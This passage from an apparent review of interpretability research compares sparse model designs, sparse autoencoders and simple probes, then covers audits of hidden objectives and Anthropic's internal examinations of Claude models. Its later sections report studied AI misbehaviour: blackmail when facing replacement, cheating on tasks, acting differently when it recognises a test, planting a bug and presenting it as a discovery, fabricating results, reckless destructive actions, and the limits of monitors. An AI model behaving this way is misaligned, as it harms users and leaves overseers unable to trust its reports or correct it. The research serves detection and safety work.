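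Because sparse models take so much compute, the OpenAI team also tried using one to explain an ordinary model. They trained the sparse model together with a series of "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the ordinary model's predictions and those produced by starting a computation in one model and crossing a bridge to finish it in the other.

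In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model so that it represented a single mark instead, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

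Both tests used four-layer models. They show that a channel with a known meaning in the sparse model can correspond to a useful direction in the ordinary one. They don't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way, which someone would need to know to trust the sparse model as an explanation of the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so bridges may have some of the faults of other decompositions.

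The team suggests two uses that don't require a sparse frontier model. Researchers could build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and learn from them what sorts of circuits to look for in other models. They could also train a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to one danger, such as deception. This would cost less, but it would explain the frontier model only on that kind of text.

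### Many neurons, few of them active

A less drastic design leaves the weights unconstrained but lets only a few neurons fire at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and only the eight with the strongest activations on a token affect the output. Many sparse autoencoders use the same TopK rule, but here it is part of the model, so there is no separate reconstruction that could introduce errors.

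To test 100 of the neurons, a language model described what activated each one, then used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from passages that did not. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 66.7% |
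| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

Most of the gain therefore came from limiting activity rather than adding neurons. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the ordinary one. It has to calculate all 8,192 inputs to find the eight strongest, so even if it then skips every inactive neuron, its MLP layers do about four times as many multiplications as the ordinary model's. This is still far less extra computation than sparse weights require.

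Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted their losses with

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP layer relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of neurons that may be active. According to this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They suggest that large models might therefore become much more interpretable at little cost. This is a big extrapolation from models that write children's stories, and they trained each version with only one random seed.

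Their hope rests partly on mixture-of-experts models, which contain blocks of neurons called experts. These blocks often make the models' layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation. In principle, Korean text and HTTP requests could go to different experts, so they would not have to share neurons. But developers normally train the experts to save computation, and Korznikov and colleagues say that the models' active units remain polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues were more optimistic about the model they studied, in which most neurons had one dominant role.

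Designers can go further and make each expert a single neuron with no nonlinear function of its own. Language models with such layers have predicted text better than ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation. In a small case study, their neurons formed clusters with related meanings and helped the models recall facts. If this holds for large models, it would be the best counterexample to the idea that making a model easier to interpret must make it perform worse. So far, there is much more evidence that these layers are efficient than that they are easy to interpret.

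Gao and colleagues would like to combine experts with sparse weights. This might reduce the computation needed, and using only some of the weights on each token might let a model have more weights without mixing its computations.

### Forcing predictions through concepts

The start-up Guide Labs puts the readable part near the model's output. In Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, it describes a "concept module" that every prediction has to pass through. The general design, known as a concept bottleneck, makes the model represent its current state as a mixture of named concepts and predict from those. If concept $i$ has strength $c_i$ and direction $v_i$, and $u_t$ is the direction that makes token $t$ more likely, then in the simplest version the token's score is

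$$\sum_i c_i\,(v_i \cdot u_t) + \epsilon \cdot u_t$$

The first part divides exactly into contributions from the concepts, so a user can see how much each concept favoured the token, or set one to zero and recalculate the prediction. The second part comes from a correction, $\epsilon$, for whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs' documentation describes this correction as small in its model.

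Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company says it can trace any token to the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to the training data. It also says the model's performance is "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

This comparison doesn't show how much the concept module hurts performance, if at all. The other models lack the module, but they also differ in their data and training methods, and a good dataset could make up for any loss the module causes. A fair test would train the same model on the same data without the module. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because the company released the model without its training code.

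In a technical report from June, Guide Labs disputes that interpretability is a "tax", reporting that both capability and interpretability improved as its models grew. But both could improve even if the tax were large. OpenAI's sparse models also improved in both respects as they grew, yet they still needed at least 100 times the computation of ordinary models. Measuring the tax requires comparing interpretable and ordinary models that use the same amount of computation.

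A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* described the design as a model whose final activations pass through something like a sparse autoencoder, with features trained to match labels. The commenter worried that such a model could look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

If predictions really do pass through the concepts, then the concepts affect the output, and the worry is too strong as stated. But the layers underneath still determine which concepts are activated. A deceptive model could calculate in those layers that a false answer would serve its purpose, then activate ordinary concepts such as "medicine" and "reassurance" to write it. The concept module would correctly explain the model's choice of words but not why it lied.

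### Can only training prevent the tangle?

Guide Labs also argues against relying on post-hoc methods. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse-engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but no systems people can reliably steer and understand. As the company's chief executive, Adebayo has an interest in this conclusion. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, the company adds that an ordinary model may never have had the separate, controllable concepts that researchers try to find in it. For example, changing two directions at once may not produce the sum of their separate effects.

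Some independent evidence supports this view. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the tool Anthropic uses for circuit tracing on a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The tool could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model, which was possible because each of its MLP layers adds up the output directions of exactly eight known neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving it the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The closest feature to each true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with it, compared with about 0.24 for random features and 1 for perfect recovery. A transcoder, which also uses the layer's input, reached 0.709. Post-hoc methods can therefore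 fail to find clean parts even when the model has them.

This supports building models whose parts nobody has to recover, but attempts to do so can still leave some computation hidden. In SoLU models, features could survive in weak activations, and in a concept-bottleneck model, reasoning can remain in the layers before the concepts. Sparse weights give the strongest protection. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says their big advantage is that they guarantee sparse interactions, with no stray connections caused by overlapping features. He adds that they come at "a terrible cost", and he accepts the drawback of having to train a special model in exchange for clean circuits.

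Others think ordinary models may not need special training. Cammarata thinks most of their neurons already have single meanings, and Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons without changing how the model was trained. If neurons become clearer as models grow, experiments with tiny models will exaggerate the benefit of a special design, because ordinary models are hardest to interpret at that size. The SoLU study gives only mixed support for this. The benefit of its design shrank in the largest model, but the ordinary neurons were no easier to interpret there than in small models, at least for someone who spent two minutes on each.

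The leading models of 2026 are much larger than any for which these designs have shown a clear benefit:

| Design | Largest scale reported | Cost or gain at that scale |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | about 50 billion parameters | No measurable loss of performance, but little or no gain in clarity |
| Sparse weights | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Eight active neurons per layer | five layers, about 21 million MLP weights | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
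| Concept module (Steerling-8B) | 8 billion parameters | No published comparison that isolates the cost |

Steerling-8B is the closest of the recent designs to a practical language model. Its training took about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but Cammarata reports examining ordinary models with up to trillions of parameters.

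A company could decide that transparency is worth a less capable model. Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that it would be a "tough sell" to ask companies to spend millions of dollars more for the same performance, even if the model became much easier to interpret. They also warned that even if people could read each neuron perfectly, a model with millions of them would be too large to understand as a whole without some way to summarise what the neurons do together.

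## Controlled tests of whether decomposition helps safety work

Decomposing a large model is expensive, and so is training one with readable parts, so developers need to know what either approach lets them do that they couldn't do more cheaply. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a simpler method the same task, usually one with a known answer. When researchers specified in advance what to detect or change, the simpler method usually did better. SAEs have done better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, though simpler methods have often matched them.

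### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, they drew 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, a choice that should, if anything, have favoured the SAEs. For each concept, the simpler methods could learn from 72 passages that contained it and 72 that did not. The test passages included near misses, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

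One of the simplest methods, difference in means, subtracts one average from another:

$$w = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer. To detect the concept in new text, the researchers calculate $w \cdot h$, which should be high when the concept is present. To steer the model towards the concept, they add a multiple of $w$ to its activations.

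Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random passage without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0.

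| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The SAE feature with the right label ranked the wrong passage higher in about 30% of pairs, compared with 6% for difference in means. For steering, only fine-tuning and a new method that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks worked nearly as well as telling the model to include the concept.

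The linear probe was almost the best detector, but steering with its direction hardly worked, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept doesn't necessarily control it. Counting words, which uses no information from inside the model, scored 0.914, so detecting these concepts isn't a demanding test of how well anyone understands the internals. The concepts were mostly ordinary subjects, unlike the hidden and rare behaviour that worries safety researchers.

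Difference in means worked despite polysemantic neurons. As in the toy models, other features can interfere with the reading, but labelled examples help the researcher find a direction that keeps the interference small on similar text. The researcher only has to deal with the overlaps that affect one concept, whereas an SAE has to separate all of them at once. However, a feature missing from the examples can still overlap with the direction and trigger the detector later.

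Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' results partly on the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Using labelled passages to choose the feature raised detection to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on much of the text in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. After discarding features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, the SAE features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, had done in the original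 benchmark, but they still did worse than prompting.

This shows that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest, which the original benchmark had cast doubt on. But Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features that matched best, while a developer usually starts from a concept and needs a feature for it. They also took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with their labels too, so their concepts may have been easier. Their method also needs tagged examples, which a developer could use to calculate a difference in means instead. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for research than for products.

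### Probes with little or faulty data

SAEs might help more when labelled data are scarce. Gemma 2 9B represents each token with 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on 20 examples can easily find some combination of those numbers that matches the labels by chance. If SAE features are the model's concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to do this.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. For each set, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two answers, then trained a probe on those features. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained on the original activations.

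Kantamneni and colleagues tried to keep either side from winning by luck. Choosing the best probe after seeing the test results favors whichever side has more probes to try. If ten equally good probes have test scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the ten will score about 0.015 above its real quality. The researchers instead imagined a practitioner who chooses a method using separate validation data and only then runs the test, and they compared this practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options.

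With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much more common than the other. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, an SAE probe did no better on data with wrong labels and often did worse on test questions that differed from the training ones.

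In one of these failures, a feature that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature responded to the English phrase but not the French one, though someone who read its label would probably have expected it to recognise the idea in either language.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using a method that records each feature's strongest activation anywhere in a passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their datasets, the share that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes could now use every token, while the ordinary probes still used only the last one. After the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE probes'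 share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the researchers wanted SAEs to win and repeatedly got promising early results, but the gains disappeared once they had built a strong baseline.

They also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 to check whether better SAEs would have changed the result. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that probing is only one use of an SAE and that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

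### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to safety work, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B, including some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), then tested the probes on different requests and jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

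A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

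The SAE caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. It ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with about 0.1% for the probe on the original activations.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in another way. One of the features that best separated their harmful requests from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed this before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to some of the linear probe's success. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used an SAE feature to discover that the AI texts in a set of human and AI texts more often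 ended in a full stop. But they could discover the same thing by looking at which tokens most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues thought their result alone was not enough reason to change direction. They also considered SAEs' failures on *AxBench* and in Kantamneni's study, a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing tasks where SAEs outperform other methods. They gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of their tools.

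In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* based a wider programme on this. It recommends that researchers begin with a task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first (such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning), and design more complex ones only if those fail. Nanda, who leads the team, cited an Anthropic investigation in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

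This is sensible advice for someone who needs a working detector next year. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected, much as Ngo did about electricity, that Newton and Darwin would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The tests can't settle that objection because they measure what current decompositions are useful for and give little evidence about what a better theory might make possible.

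### Whether these were the right tests

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability and auditing at Anthropic, thinks the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. He argues that even if an SAE had split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. He therefore sees the results as evidence more about when interpretability is useful than about SAEs. He also counts a linear probe as an interpretability method only if somebody studies the direction it finds.

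This is a good defense of SAEs, but it doesn't support the argument that polysemanticity must be solved first. If a perfect decomposition wouldn't improve the detection of harmful intent, developers don't need one for that purpose.

A commenter in the same discussion objected that the people who label a dataset decide what "harmful intent" means, and the model may use a slightly different concept. A linear probe trained on the labels will learn the labellers' concept, while the SAE may have found the model's. In that case, the SAE will score worse than the probe even though its feature better predicts what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of understanding, but DeepMind deliberately avoided it by labelling requests as harmful whether or not the model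 refused them.

Nanda replied to Marks that he would have been happy if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He thinks most good uses of SAEs are in generating hypotheses and discovering the unexpected. Linear probes are less suited to this because someone has to decide what each one should detect. Studying a trained probe can still turn up surprises, though, as it did with the full stops.

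Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He sees more value in cases where developers know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolate it. For example, a model might answer questions by saying what is true or by saying what the user believes, and both methods give the same answer whenever the user is right. Developers who can't tell when the user is wrong can't collect the examples that would distinguish the two methods.

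His own test of this used a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. In the training data, everyone in one profession was a man and everyone in the other was a woman. A difference in means between the two groups is then roughly

$$w = d_{\text{profession}} + d_{\text{gender}}$$

and more data of the same kind won't separate the two parts. With an SAE, a person can look through the features that the classifier uses, remove those about gender, and keep those about the work. Marks and his co-authors did this successfully without any examples that separated profession from gender.

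Of all the tasks here, this one gives the best reason to want separated meanings, because the usual shortcut fails however well anyone carries it out. But the demonstration was weaker than it looked. Other researchers got good results by deleting gendered words such as "she" from the biographies, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. Someone in the discussion also asked whether developers would be unable to create the missing data if they put as much effort into it as into interpretability. They might well be unable to for a question such as whether a very capable model believes what it says, but nobody has yet run a convincing test on a case like that.

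Marks also doubts that exhaustive, accurate interpretability is much more valuable than vague, approximate interpretability. He concedes that people who valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, which requires a complete list of features, have reason to be disappointed.

Chris Potts, one of the *AxBench* researchers, was harsher about SAEs in 2026 but more hopeful about interpretability. In his view, the field committed to SAEs before there was much evidence for them, then turned against them too abruptly when a few influential people lost confidence. He thinks this also made people more sceptical of interpretability as a whole, which the evidence did not justify. He estimates that training Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, which all these studies used, would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computation, and says thousands of small supervised detectors would be cheaper.

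Potts helped develop rival methods, which replace part of a model's activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as predicted. He admits that these methods also have a weakness, since a powerful enough search can find apparent structure even in a random network. His remedy is to test whether the structure still predicts results on new cases.

### Finding a problem that somebody has planted

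Investigating a model without knowing what is wrong with it is different from detecting a named concept. To test this kind of investigation, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created a model with a hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others without being trained to. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly, based on what it had learned about them.

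Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

The teams with access to the model's internals also had the training data, which contained documents describing the biases, and only one team lacked this access. The result is often taken as evidence for looking inside models, but we can't tell from it how much the internals contributed. Marks has since said that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good alternative to SAEs for this investigation, which suggests to him that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. None of the teams needed a complete list of features. The game therefore shows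 that a partial decomposition can help investigators find a hidden objective, but not that decomposition was necessary.

Human audits are too slow to repeat many times, so Anthropic's Bricken and colleagues built AI agents to do them. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent investigating the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

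*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secretly opposing AI regulation. The models were trained not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that used another language model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't make the agent more successful, because it had to know when to use them and how to interpret the results. Separating features better wouldn't necessarily help the agent do this.

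### Traces of narrow training

Planted problems may also be unusually easy to find from the inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Some believed false facts about baking, for instance, and one had developed a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts from the web and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

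$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

The texts had nothing to do with baking or cats. But when the researchers converted these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the training, depending on the model. Adding the average to the activations made the model write text resembling its training data.

Nobody had to decompose the activations first because averaging was enough. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by the same small amount on every text, while the rest of the change varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 texts, the random part of the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a constant shift of 0.1 stands out. Interference from unrelated features mostly cancels in the same way, even if every neuron involved is polysemantic.

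Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent, which could also put five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general purpose of the training for 30 of the 33 models (91%). The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even though it could use 50 prompts. Subtracting the two versions' activations therefore gave the agent a large advantage.

It is also a reason to distrust tests that use such models. The researchers think the constant shift is a form of overfitting, because every training example concerned the same subject. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed in unrelated text, and when half the training text was unrelated, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A real problem that emerged from months of varied training would probably be much harder to find than a planted one.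 More elaborate tools could then have a better chance against simple subtraction, but researchers would need more realistic planted problems to test this.

### Directions that change misaligned behaviour

Researchers have also used model internals to explain and reduce bad behaviour that they did not plant directly. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used an SAE on GPT-4o to study this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning, then steered the model with them to see which affected its behaviour.

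The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better. The feature also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. This is one of the best results for SAEs in safety research because the researchers didn't have to guess in advance that a persona was involved.

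OpenAI's researchers needed a decomposition good enough to contain one useful feature, which is much less than solving polysemanticity. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later found something similar without an SAE in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on good answers from its average on bad ones. Removing the resulting direction greatly reduced misalignment, including in models fine-tuned on different data. The SAE may still give a better explanation, since "toxic persona" is more informative about the cause than "the direction of bad answers". OpenAI's researchers also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to repair the model, which requires no interpretation.

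*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) used averages from the start. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations to get a direction for each emotion. It tested the directions in a scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction increased the rate, and adding the "calm" one reduced it.

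The "desperate" direction also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning seemed calm, so someone who read only the text would have had no sign of what was driving the behaviour. This supports looking inside models, but again the researchers used stories about a concept they had already thought of, and did not have to separate the meanings of individual neurons.

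A direction found by averaging may overlap with others, so adding the "desperate" direction could also strengthen something related, such as urgency, which could cause part of the effect. An accurate decomposition would help researchers separate the two. It might also help somewhat with security, since researchers have found that attackers could exploit polysemantic structure.

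## Evidence from audits and monitoring of deployed models

Developers have to decide whether to release models before anyone has solved polysemanticity, and at least one company, Anthropic, now examines its models' internals before deciding. It describes this work in the system cards it publishes with new models. Its auditors have repeatedly found things that a model's words and actions didn't show, most often that the model had classified a situation as a test. But in the published cases where a company revised its judgment of a model's safety, it did so because of the model's behavior.

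### What auditors found inside Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) introduced the company's most capable model at the time. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of part of the card, Anthropic's tools included an SAE, directions for emotions, and a system that turns activations into text. The SAE covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to find the features that had influenced a given behaviour. These features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

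The model took destructive actions more often when steered towards positive emotions and less often when steered towards negative ones. This would have been hard to predict from the earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a "desperate" direction increased blackmail and a "calm" one reduced it. Developers therefore can't assume that a more cheerful model is safer.

The companion summary *Section 4a* reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, the model's activations indicated that it was considering, without saying so, whether it was being tested. Occasionally the activations indicated that it was working out how a grader would score its answer, although its written reasoning didn't mention a grader.

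Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The actions were visible in the transcripts, but the internal evidence helps to distinguish a model that doesn't know a rule from one that knows the rule and breaks it. This distinction matters because explaining the rule again would help only if the model didn't know it.

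None of this required a complete list of features, because the auditors usually had a particular action to explain and needed only the features that were active when the model took it. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because an SAE may lack the relevant feature or have absorbed it into another.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

A method from July 2026 does without an SAE altogether. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

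$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale the result, and apply the matrix $W_U$ that the model itself uses to score the next token:

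$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

The words with the highest scores are the readout.

The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally stands for from what it happens to do in one text. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score of "fake" by 2 in each of 1,000 texts, while a push along a second direction raises it by 200 in one text and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 2 and 0.2, so the lens associates "fake" with the first direction, even though the second had a far larger effect in one text.

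The lens doesn't require anyone to label neurons or train a second network. It measures only the neurons' combined effect on the output, so it doesn't matter whether the neurons that contribute to a direction are polysemantic. Superposition remains, though, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The words' directions therefore overlap, and many different mixtures of words can describe the same activation. The researchers handle this as an SAE does, by preferring a mixture of few words, usually no more than 25. They call the set of activations that such mixtures can produce the J-space.

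To test whether these directions control what the model says, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the readout. They then swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activation and left everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

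They also averaged activations to find directions for whole concepts, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only 6–7% of the concept's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the part outside. So a small part of the representation determines what the model can report, and most of the representation has some other function.

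These tests are less independent than they look, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the output. They found better evidence in a task where the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while calculating 3² − 2 without writing it down. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, although neither number appeared in the text.

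Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but did badly on tasks that needed more complicated reasoning. Outsiders can try the lens on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. The audits of Claude, however, depend on access that only Anthropic can give.

### From readouts to audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the blackmail scenario from the emotion experiments. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The released version of Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments connected with tests, such as "scenario" and "simulation", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

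Removing the directions was more valuable in this experiment than the readouts. In 71% of the ordinary runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, so a person could have learned this by reading. Removing the directions reduced that figure to 3% and showed that recognising the test had been restraining the model, which nobody could have learned from the transcripts alone. Recognising the test explains only part of the good behaviour, since the altered model still refused in 93% of runs, generally on ethical grounds. Some of the removed words, such as "fake" and "sham", may also help a model reason about dishonesty in general, which could account for some of the change.

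In another audit, an investigator sent Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up cheerful results instead. The lens readouts on the investigator's results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model ignored them because it took them for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false information in material a model reads.

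Claude Opus 4.6 once failed to find a bug in some software, so it planted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word about deception.

The word "fake" appeared in all three cases, but it referred to the scenario in one, to material someone had sent the model in another, and to the model's own fabrication in the third. A monitor that flagged "fake" would not distinguish a model that has detected deception from one that is deceiving. This is much the same problem as polysemanticity, even though the readout consists entirely of plain English words. The researchers acknowledge that the lens produces a bag of concepts and doesn't show how they fit together.

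The researchers report that the lens can identify only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" comes out as two separate words. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense. The researchers haven't measured how often these later readouts fail, so the error rate is unknown. They also found that a model can do routine things, such as using the past tense correctly, without putting the relevant concept in the J-space. They warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

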